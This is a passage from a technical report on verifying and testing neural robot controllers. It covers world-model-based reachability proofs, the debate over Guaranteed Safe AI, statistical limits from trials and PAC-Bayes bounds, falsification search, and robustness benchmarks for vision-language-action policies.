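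These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To measure how much that leaves out, the researchers searched for the generated image closest to each training image. The generator they used generally produced good matches. Another generator, trained differently, produced only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes. A proof using that generator could have been mathematically correct without covering any view that includes a dash. Even the better generator sometimes produced images with odd flaws when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so the researchers excluded those values from the proof. They left other weather and times of day for future work.

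### World models in place of the camera

More recent studies replace the camera with a world model, a network that learns to predict observations from the state of the world. Developers also use world models to test robots in simulation. The studies differ in how they handle variation between images of the same state.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the extra numbers, so their world model produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that nobody can say what range is right for a number with no physical meaning. Researchers therefore choose a wide range, and the verifier has to consider images that the camera would never produce. In their four benchmarks, the bounds on how well the system meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times as wide with a GAN as with their model.

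The proof then covers only a world without clouds or shadows, where the same state always looks the same. The researchers' world model also reproduces some pixels better than others. During its training, they covered one patch of an image at a time and measured how much the controller's output changed. They then gave more weight to errors in the pixels that affected the output most.

Even without the extra numbers, the images and the controller caused most of the looseness in the computed sets. Geng and colleagues compared these sets with thousands of simulated runs and estimated that the world model and controller together accounted for 67% to 78% of the looseness on average, and more when the starting ranges were wide. The rest came from the equations of motion.

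They used this finding to decide how to split the starting set. In their cart-pole benchmark, a single image doesn't show how fast the cart is moving, but the speed affects every later image. For each variable, the program tries cutting the set in half, simulates a run from the centre of each half and adds up the differences between the commands in the two runs. It then makes the cut with the largest total. With 800 seconds of computing, this left 8.18% of the starting states undecided, compared with 21.88% when the program halved every variable. On a braking car it left 55.55% undecided, which was still less than any other method they tried. These runs lasted only 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds for the cart and two seconds for the car.

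In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept a few extra numbers but tied each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. The state determines the shapes in the image, and these numbers change only the image's appearance. People can then understand a proof's conditions, because they are ranges of distance, speed and lighting. The proof also covers lighting that changes completely from one image to the next. Real lighting changes less than that, so this simplification can't make the proof wrong.

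Their main test was a car that has to stop before it hits an obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away, moving at up to 30 metres per second, and a network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and followed each cell for up to 11.9 seconds, with 20 commands a second. They used an existing GAN for the greyscale version so they could compare their verifier with the one by Cai, Fan and Bak.

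| Model of the camera | Verifier | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

A cell counts as unsafe if a simulation finds at least one failure that starts in it. A third of the cells are unsafe by this definition, but most of these failures happen because the car physically cannot stop in time. Full braking slows it by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from its top speed. By that calculation, no controller could prevent a collision in about 32% of the starting states.

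Much of the progress came from working backwards from a collision. The set of states the verifier computes forwards gets looser with each of the 238 steps, so Akinwande and colleagues stopped the forward computation partway and computed which states could still lead to a collision in the time left. If the two sets don't overlap, the cell is safe. This settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells.

The colour version had no earlier results for comparison because its existing GAN was too large for the graphics processor's memory. The new world model has about 1/130 as many parameters and reproduces images more faithfully. Almost all of the 1,825 undecided cells had not yet been analysed, and the researchers estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

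They also replaced the network that reads the distance, because the original uses attention. They spent about 10 GPU-hours on each of several versions and proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They proved 55 with an attention network of similar size, and only 10 with one as large as the original. But the large attention network was the most accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres instead of 38, so choosing the easiest network to verify would give the car less accurate distance estimates.

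### Small shifts of a robot arm's camera

The controllers in these studies are small. A robot that handles household objects usually has a much larger network for processing images, and the bounds on that network's possible outputs become too loose to be useful. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore verified only the smaller network that turns the image network's output into movements. They left the image network unchanged, compressed its output to 32 numbers, and passed sets of these compressed outputs through the smaller network.

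The researchers wanted to know how far the commands can change if the camera turns by up to one degree and moves by up to a millimetre along each axis. Shifts like these happen when a camera mount warms up or works loose. During training, they put a small box around the 32 numbers, computed a zonotope that contains all the resulting commands, and penalized the network if the zonotope was too wide. The policy uses flow matching, which adds the network's output to its input. Treating the input and output as independent would cause the same error as with the corridor robot, so the researchers used shared unknowns for both.

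Since no proof connects the camera's position to the 32 numbers, the final guarantee is statistical. The researchers took 200 starting arrangements of a simulated task in which an arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. For each one, they shifted the camera at random and recorded the largest change in any movement command. The second-largest of these 200 values is the limit. For a new arrangement and a new shift drawn in the same way, the change has at least a 99% probability of staying within the limit.

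In the median of three training runs, this limit was 0.111 in the policy's units after set-based training, compared with 0.191 after ordinary training and 0.138 after training against the worst changes a search could find. All the runs with set-based training kept a success rate of at least 85%. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, however, only three policies with set-based training reached that rate, as did one without it.

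The zonotopes are still too loose to provide a useful hard guarantee. Even after set-based training, they were typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change a search could find within the same box. The statistical limit applies to each command separately, so it doesn't show where the arm ends up after a hundred slightly different commands.

### The modelled world and the real one

Every proof in this section is about a model, and small details of the model can change the result. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a network swings a pendulum and has to keep it within certain angles. Three tools proved that it does, assuming the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation with the same network and pendulum.

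A model doesn't have to be exact, though. Suppose the floor of the corridor is uneven and pushes the robot sideways by an unknown amount *w* in each step:

*x*′ = 0.5*x* + *w*

If *w* is never more than 0.1 metres in either direction, the robot ends up within 0.2 metres of the line. The proof holds for every such floor, so nobody needs to measure the bumps. But if the engineers know so little about the floor that they have to allow for 1.5 metres, the computed range grows to ±3 metres and includes the walls. The model is still correct, but it can no longer be used to prove that the robot won't hit them.

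Researchers disagree about whether models of the open world can be both correct and useful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Clark Barrett, one of the paper's 17 authors, also worked on Reluplex and on the braking car.

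Critics replied that a proof about symbols doesn't carry over to physical things. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of a computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out design errors, but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers a proposal that would require predicting biological effects, and says the necessary modelling is far beyond the state of the art.

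Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered this talk and an essay by Andrew Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a model only has to be a sound over-approximation, like the corridor with a limit on *w*. A model can give an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Ammann also suggests monitoring the system in use and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the model. In another reply, Martinez Suñe rejects Dickson's description of the approach as a promise of zero failures, because the specification can instead limit the probability of harm.

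In the comments on Ammann's post, one critic called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be tight enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. Another commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. A defender answered that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test it.

The braking car partly meets the request for a demonstration. Its bounds were tight enough to settle all 10,000 cells in the greyscale version. But the state is only two numbers, and the images come from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces. Testing the model on sample images can show that it is usually close, but a sound over-approximation would have to include every image the camera could take.

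Whether such a model is useful in a home depends on the requirement and on how much time the proof has to cover. Suppose a robot must not hit anyone, and its model assumes only that people move at no more than 2 metres per second. Within a tenth of a second, a person can move 20 centimetres, and the robot can keep that much clear. Within five seconds, the same person could be anywhere in the living room, so no route through it would be provably safe. For a requirement such as "the towel is folded", no comparable limit would cover everything a towel can do.

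Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, concedes in the same comments that proving properties of large transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. Omohundro instead proposes a gatekeeper, a separate program that allows an action only if it comes with a proof that the action meets the specification. The proof then doesn't have to cover the large network, but the gatekeeper still needs a world model, which for a household robot has to include where the people are.

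## What testing can say about situations it did not include

A proof about a robot needs a model of its surroundings, while a test can use the real surroundings but covers only one situation per trial. If the tested situations are a random sample of those the robot will meet, testers can use statistics to calculate a limit on how often it will fail in the rest.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

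Suppose a robot fails in a fraction *p* of situations, and engineers pick *n* situations at random, each independently of the others. The chance that the robot gets through all of them without failing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A robot that fails in 1% of situations has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials and a 5% chance of passing 300. Passing 300 trials is good evidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1%, because a less reliable robot would rarely pass them all.

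The limit for any *n* is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

Showing that a robot is 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, seven times as many as Figure ran in its 30 homes. If the robot fails once in *n* trials, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the engineers need about 4,700 trials instead. Showing that it fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million without a failure. The robot that Rachman and colleagues imagine makes 10,000 movements a day, so if each movement counts as a trial, it would have to work for 300 days without a mistake.

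This calculation does not depend on the number of parameters, so three thousand trials without a failure support the same conclusion about a network with seven parameters as about one with billions. This gives testing a great advantage over formal verification.

Most robot experiments are much smaller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least 83.2%. The formula above would give about 86%, because the survey uses a slightly more cautious interval. It takes about 356 trials of each policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

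### 271 million driverless miles

Fatal road accidents are so rare that the same calculation leads to enormous distances. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they do as well or better:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
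|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of autonomous vehicles before their release. At the time of their study, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

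Its successor, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since come close to the smallest of the figures for deaths. Waymo's data page says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died in accidents over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just show that Waymo's cars do no worse. The company has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths and doesn't report them separately.

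The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance in the same areas. They also imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 for human drivers. Chance can't explain differences that large. The data are the company's own, but they rest on crash reports that a federal order requires, and anyone can download them. Human drivers don't report all their crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the count of all crashes with injuries.

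Waymo calls this retrospective validation because it collected the miles in cities where its taxi service already operates. The record pools many versions of the software, because splitting it by version would leave too few miles for each. A new version could therefore behave worse without changing the total much. People at a remote centre sometimes help the cars with unusual situations, so the record covers the cars and their helpers together. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it.

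### When the tests miss a kind of situation

Snow is an example of a general problem. Suppose a robot has a failure rate of 0.1% in the kinds of situations that engineers have tested, but 1% of real situations are of a kind they never tested. In the worst case, it fails in all of those:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

The overall failure rate could be eleven times the rate measured in testing. More trials in the same kinds of situations would hardly help, because the overall rate could still be 1% even if the robot never failed in those situations.

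A test doesn't have to include every kind of situation. If engineers draw 3,000 situations at random from the robot's real use, the more common a kind is, the more likely it is to appear in the sample. The 3/*n* limit then covers even the kinds that don't appear, because they are unlikely to be common. But such a sample is hard to draw. Nobody has a list of all the homes where a robot will work over the next ten years, and people who volunteer their homes for trials may keep them tidier than most.

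The trials must also be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. For example, a robot might complete 3,000 trials without a failure in 30 homes, 100 in each. If large mirrors confuse the robot and none of the homes has one, all 3,000 trials miss the problem. The trials sample only 30 homes, so the upper bound on the share of homes where the robot has such a problem is 3/30, or 10%.

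Even a perfect sample gives no assurance about any particular situation. A robot that makes beds can fail every time a cat is asleep on the duvet and still be 99.9% reliable overall, if a cat is there fewer than one time in a thousand.

### Guarantees from the training data

Trials on a real robot are expensive, so researchers have tried to get guarantees from the training data instead. The 3/*n* limit doesn't apply to that data, because training has fitted the policy to it. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory corrects for this by adding a penalty.

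Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the theory to robots. Before training, the engineers choose a probability distribution *P*₀ over possible policies. Training changes it to another distribution, *P*, from which the robot picks its policy at random. With *N* training environments, the following holds with probability 1 − *δ*:

failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training + √[(KL(*P*‖*P*₀) + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / 2*N*]

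KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *P* has moved from *P*₀. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as training gives more probability to policies that were unlikely under *P*₀.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that had to cross a field of 20 to 40 cylinders without hitting any. It had 50 policies to choose from. They used a sharper version of the formula with *δ* = 0.01, and estimated the true success rate from 100,000 new fields.

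| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

These guarantees are close to the truth, but a large number of parameters can weaken them. For neural networks, Majumdar and colleagues give each parameter its own bell curve, and the divergence is a sum over all the parameters. With 1,000 environments, the penalty in the formula above reaches 1 when the divergence is about 2,000, and the bound then guarantees nothing. A policy with 5 billion parameters would reach that divergence if each parameter contributed 0.0000004. Fresh trials avoid the penalty because the policy was not trained on them.

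Conformal prediction is another way to get a guarantee from a sample. Huang and colleagues used it to set their limit for the robot arm with a shifting camera at the second-largest of 200 measured changes. If a new case comes from the same source, its change is equally likely to take any rank among the 201 values. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/201, or about 1%.

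Like the 3/*n* limit, both guarantees assume that the new situation comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The "new environments" in the table were new arrangements of the same kinds of cylinders, so that guarantee does not cover a field with a moving dog in it. The conformal argument about ranks does not hold if the new case comes from a different source, such as a camera that someone has knocked over.

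The assumption can fail even if the surroundings stay the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a conformal threshold holds only for the policy used to calibrate it. A new policy takes the robot through different states, which changes the distribution of the measurements. The paper proposes adding a margin that depends on how much the new policy differs from the old one.

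### What engineers have to know about the shift

Some guarantees allow for distribution shift, but engineers have to supply a limit on its size. Majumdar and colleagues use a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and training environments.

For example, suppose cluttered rooms make up 5% of the training rooms and 20% of the real ones, with no other difference between the two groups. The divergence is

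0.2 · ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.95) ≈ 0.14

If a policy fails in 5% of the training rooms, a limit of 0.14 guarantees only that it fails in at most 20% of the real ones. The failure rate reaches 20% if the cluttered rooms are exactly the ones where the policy fails.

This version of the guarantee applies when familiar situations occur in different proportions. If even 1% of real situations are of a kind that cannot occur in the training distribution, the divergence is infinite because its formula divides by zero. The guarantee requires a finite limit on the divergence, so it doesn't apply in that case.

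*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) instead measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training situations would have to move to become the real ones. This distance can be finite even for situations that never occurred in training. The paper's guarantee adds *ρL* to the ordinary one, where *ρ* is the largest shift the engineers allow for and *L* is the most that the robot's loss, a measure of how badly it performs, can rise per unit of distance.

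They tested this in simulation on a simple linear system with two state variables, applying random disturbances over ten steps. When they shifted the disturbances, the actual cost exceeded the ordinary PAC-Bayes limit at every training set size they tried. The new limit held, as it should, because the shift stayed within the allowed *ρ* of 0.08.

A household robot would also need a value for *ρ*, and it is hard to say how far a living room with a cat is from one without. *L* has to hold for all situations, including untested ones. It can be found with a short calculation for a linear system, but a deep network would require the kind of proof that is difficult for verifiers.

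### Why code coverage says little about a network

Software engineers also judge whether they have tested enough by measuring statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. If no test runs the lines that handle an empty battery, the engineers know to test that case next.

Pei, Wang and colleagues explain in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that code coverage is meaningless for a neural network, because any single input runs all of the code. Testing the braking network *f*₂ at 10 metres carries out every multiplication and addition in the program, so coverage is 100%, but the test gives no indication that the car will brake fully at 80 metres.

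Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of units that at least one test has activated. This works well for *f*₂. Tests up to 50 metres never activate its extra ReLU, so only one of its two ReLUs is covered, and the engineers know that their tests missed something.

But they could activate that ReLU with a test at 50.1 metres, where the brake command is only 0.003. Coverage would then be complete, but they would still not know that the network brakes fully at 80 metres. Neuron coverage also ignores which ReLUs are active together. In the speed controller from the start of this report, one test at five metres activates both ReLUs but leaves two of the network's three linear rules untested. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs to cover but perhaps 20 billion regions.

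The measure may be more useful as a guide to finding new tests. DeepXplore, a program by Pei and colleagues, changes an existing image to activate a chosen unit, using only realistic changes such as a different brightness. Another of their programs, DeepTest, adds fog or rain to road scenes for self-driving cars.

Nobody has recorded the correct steering angle for every foggy image, so DeepTest checks that the network's angle for a foggy image is close to its angle for the original. The testing programs found thousands of errors in image classifiers, driving networks and other systems. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such checks apply to individual inputs and that one can only hope the results hold for others.

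### Searching for failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures, because most of them test situations the robot already handles well. Falsification instead uses the result of each trial to choose the next one, which requires a score for how close the robot came to breaking a rule.

Temporal logic can provide such a score, called robustness. If the rule is "always stay at least 0.5 metres away from people", the robustness of a run is the robot's smallest distance from a person during the run, minus 0.5. A run with a smallest distance of 0.6 metres scores 0.1, and one with a smallest distance of 0.3 metres scores −0.2, which is negative because the robot broke the rule. The search changes the starting conditions in whatever direction lowers the score.

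In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) use these scores to assess policies whose internals are hidden, as a regulator might have to. For each rule, they calculate the total, worst and average score of the violations in a set of recorded runs. They used the results to retrain policies for a Mario Kart racing game and a mobile robot. Compliance with six rules rose by 43.8% on average, but the violations became less severe for only three of the six. ROVER scores the runs it receives and does not search for rare failures.

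A search can easily miss a failure if the score does not indicate where the failure is. Suppose the output of *f*₂ must not exceed 0.1 at any distance above 40 metres. The output is zero from 30 to 50 metres, so small steps from 45 metres produce no change that could guide the search. If the search starts at 51 metres, it detects that the output rises with distance and reaches a violation just beyond 53 metres.

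Adaptive stress testing extends the search to events that unfold over time. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances at each step, such as how a pedestrian moves or how noisy a sensor is. It earns a higher reward if the robot fails and if the disturbances are likely. Without the reward for likely disturbances, it would learn to cause collisions through implausible events, such as a pedestrian leaping five metres sideways.

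Red-teaming a vision-language-action model means searching for instructions and scenes that make the robot fail. The tester, who may be a person or another AI model, might rephrase "put the mug on the shelf", add a second mug or move the lamp. The number of possible changes is practically unlimited, so the tester has to guess which might matter.

Developers can build the search into training. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021), a generative model learns to produce environments, such as objects for a robot to grasp. The method then searches for environments in which the policy is expected to do badly, adds them to the training data and retrains the policy. It limits how far the new environments can differ from the original data, so developers again have to decide how large a shift to allow.

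When a search finds a failure, anyone can confirm it by repeating the run under the same conditions. But the search doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use. To estimate that, engineers also need to know how common the conditions are. If low sun dazzles a car's camera on 0.1% of drives and the car fails on a fifth of those, this adds 0.02 percentage points to its failure rate.

A search that finds no failures proves little. For example, a robot might drop a mug only if the mug stands within a strip one millimetre wide on a table one metre across. A random position has a 0.1% chance of being in the strip, so it takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of finding the failure. If the robot fails only when a lamp also stands in an equally narrow strip, it takes about 3 million tries. A directed search, which uses the scores of earlier tries to choose the next ones, can be much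 faster, but only if the score changes as the mug and the lamp get closer to their strips.

### Simulated trials and real ones

Simulators make it practical to run large numbers of trials. Each simulated run of Majumdar and colleagues' wheeled robot took about 0.01 seconds, so 3 million trials would take just over eight hours. Simulators can also replay events that are too rare or too dangerous to test on a road. Waymo reports a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

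The 3/*n* limit from such trials applies to the simulated robot. Whether it also applies to the real one depends on how well the simulator matches reality, and researchers have to check that match with real trials.

Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated environments to derive a guarantee that a small drone would avoid all obstacles in at least 88.6% of new environments. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in a netted area. That result is consistent with the guarantee, but also with a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

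Sakano and colleagues made a similar check in 2025 with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. After retraining, the real robot complied with the rule on smooth movement 27% more often, which is evidence that the improvement extended beyond simulation. The 27% figure can't be compared directly with the average of 43.8%, because that average covers six rules and includes the racing game.

The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) lists newer simulators for robots that handle objects, including GE-Sim 2.0, which is based on a learned video model. This world model predicts the camera images after each action, and the policy responds to those images as if they were real. Developers don't have to program how a towel moves, for example, because the model learns it from recordings.

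But a video model is also a large neural network with its own untested situations. If the recordings it was trained on contain no sleeping cats, it may predict that the cat stays asleep while the robot pulls away the duvet. The simulated trial then counts as a success, although a real cat might jump at the robot's arm. Such errors are most likely in unfamiliar situations, where simulated tests would be most valuable.

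To correct for a simulator's errors, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. In a simple version, engineers repeat some of the simulated situations on the real robot. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated situations. In 50 of those, it succeeds 46 times in simulation but 41 times on the real robot. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 10 percentage points in these 50 situations, so the engineers lower their overall estimate to 80%.

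This estimate is more precise than one from the 50 real trials alone if the simulated and real results usually agree for the same situation. If they agree no more often than chance, the simulated trials don't improve the estimate. The correction also works only if the 50 situations are a random sample of real use. If none of them includes a cat, the correction can't reveal errors in how the simulator models cats.

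## How robot policies behave when conditions change

Engineers can't test a robot in every situation, but they can find out which kinds of change it can handle. They take a trained policy, change one thing about a task it normally completes, such as the camera's angle, and run the task again. Most of these experiments start from LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tabletop chores in four sets of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

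Good policies succeed in more than 90% of ordinary LIBERO trials. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that a person would hardly notice. A policy could therefore do well by repeating memorized motions.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the 40 tasks in seven ways. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, replaced the textures of the table and background, added blur and other noise to the images, or rearranged the objects. This gave 10,030 altered tasks, and the standard procedure is to run a policy once on each. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, later ran newer policies on the same tasks, mostly twice each. The table shows success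 rates for three of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested and, in the last column, for π0.5 in the later runs.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 68.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| Wording | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 86.3% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 96.3% |
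| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 96.2% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 87.5% |

Moving the camera lowered the success rates of the ten original policies by an average of 62 percentage points. A new starting pose lowered them by 60 points, and a new background by only 23. The newer π0.5 performs much better under all seven changes, but it still fails in almost a third of the runs with a moved camera.

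A robot policy can handle one kind of change well and another poorly. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy that succeeds in 96.2% of runs with a new starting pose but only 60.9% with a moved camera. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy with a 4-billion-parameter backbone succeeds in about 94% of runs with new lighting or backgrounds, but only 60.8% with a new starting pose and 65.7% with a moved camera.

A success rate can also hide changes in how the robot moves. When the camera was moved, π0.5 and another policy, VLANeXt, had similar success rates of 69.7% and 68.0% on the Spatial tasks. But π0.5's successful runs typically took 22.5% longer than usual and were 24.1% jerkier, while VLANeXt's took 4.2% longer and were 3.2% jerkier. In one of π0.5's runs, the robot dropped the bowl and picked it up again, which still counted as a success.

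### Moved objects and new requests

Zhou and colleagues tested three policies with 50 runs per task. The *LIBERO PRO Webpage* gives their success rates, here for the Goal tasks:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects' colour, texture or size | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Wording | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| A different task with familiar parts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
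| Surroundings | 98% | 39% | 46% |

With the objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs, far below its 87.5% for changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus. One reason is that the LIBERO-Plus figure includes scenes where the researchers only added extra objects. Success also depends on how far the objects are moved, so a success rate for moved objects means little without the distance. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object progressively farther, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond about 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

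The two benchmarks' results also differ when the surroundings change. In LIBERO-Plus, new backgrounds lowered OpenVLA's success rate more than π0's. In LIBERO-PRO, new surroundings sharply lowered the success rates of π0 and π0.5 but left OpenVLA's unchanged. The benchmarks may have used different versions of OpenVLA, since its 98% success rate on unaltered Goal tasks is well above the 79.2% that other researchers list for it.

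### Does the best policy stay the best?

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies with 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. They altered images and instructions, delayed the robot's commands, added errors to its joint readings and changed how heavy or slippery the objects were. They ran each policy five times on each of 40 tasks at every strength of every change, and compared these 13,200 runs per policy with 200 unaltered ones.

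| Policy | Unaltered tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.00% | 57.38% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% |

AVA-VLA did slightly better than CogACT on unaltered tasks but almost nine percentage points worse on altered ones, so choosing between them by their unaltered-task scores would have favored the more fragile policy. But those scores differed by only two successes in 200 runs, and the other six policies kept the same order when the tasks were altered. Scores on unaltered tasks do seem to separate strong policies from weak ones, but they help little in choosing between policies that all score around 95%.

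The test set-up may have caused part of the drop. π0.5's success rate fell by 23 percentage points, to about 74%, with each of three changes, which were faint image noise, slightly dimmer light and mild image compression. It is odd that such minor and unrelated changes had the same large effect. The limit of 220 steps per run may explain this, since other evaluations allow up to 520 steps for the Long tasks, which make up a quarter of the total. If the limit affected the altered runs more than the unaltered ones, it would exaggerate the effect of every change.

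As motion blur increased, π0.5's success rate fell from 65% to 34.5% and then to 0.5%, while TBD-VLA's stayed between 64.5% and 66.5%. A limit that applied equally to all of these runs can't have caused this difference.

### A different simulator and a real arm

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such results extend beyond LIBERO, using another simulator with 28 tasks, some for one robot arm and some for two. It compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy trained from scratch. Both learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. The tests covered 19 kinds of change, including new colours, camera positions, instructions and object sizes, with 200 runs for each combination of task and change.

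| Policy and set-up | Success without changes | Average drop with visual changes | Average drop with reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, one arm | 29.2% | 28.6 points | 0.3 points |
| ACT, two arms | 44.5% | 29.1 points | 0.6 points |
| π0.5, one arm | 21.2% | 7.7 points | 19.2 points |
| π0.5, two arms | 12.6% | 9.9 points | 24.0 points |

The drops exclude tasks where a policy originally succeeded less than 10% of the time, so π0.5 can lose 24 points even though its overall average is 12.6%. The paper also reports some drops relative to the original success rate, and by that measure rewording lowers the two-armed π0.5's success rate by 63.6%.

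π0.5 lost far fewer points than ACT when the scene looked different, but ACT had more success to lose. Random starting positions for the objects were hard for both. With two arms, they reduced ACT's success by 40.9% of its original level and π0.5's by 51.4%.

Morgan and colleagues then trained ACT on a real arm for five tasks and ran 20 trials of each task under seven conditions. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones, but the simulator was better at predicting the relative effect of a change. When the researchers expressed each success rate as a share of the rate without changes, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. This is evidence that the simulated failures are not just quirks of the simulator, though it comes from one policy and the real trials did not include a moved camera.

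### Policies that ignore the instruction

New wording did little harm to some of the policies, which may handle language well or may make little use of it. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell sharply only on the Long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still went for the original object.

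Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx", the robot still fetched the salad dressing. If every training scene comes with only one request, a policy can choose the right task from the picture alone. A policy that ignores the instruction then fits the training data as well as one that uses it, which makes this a case of underspecification.

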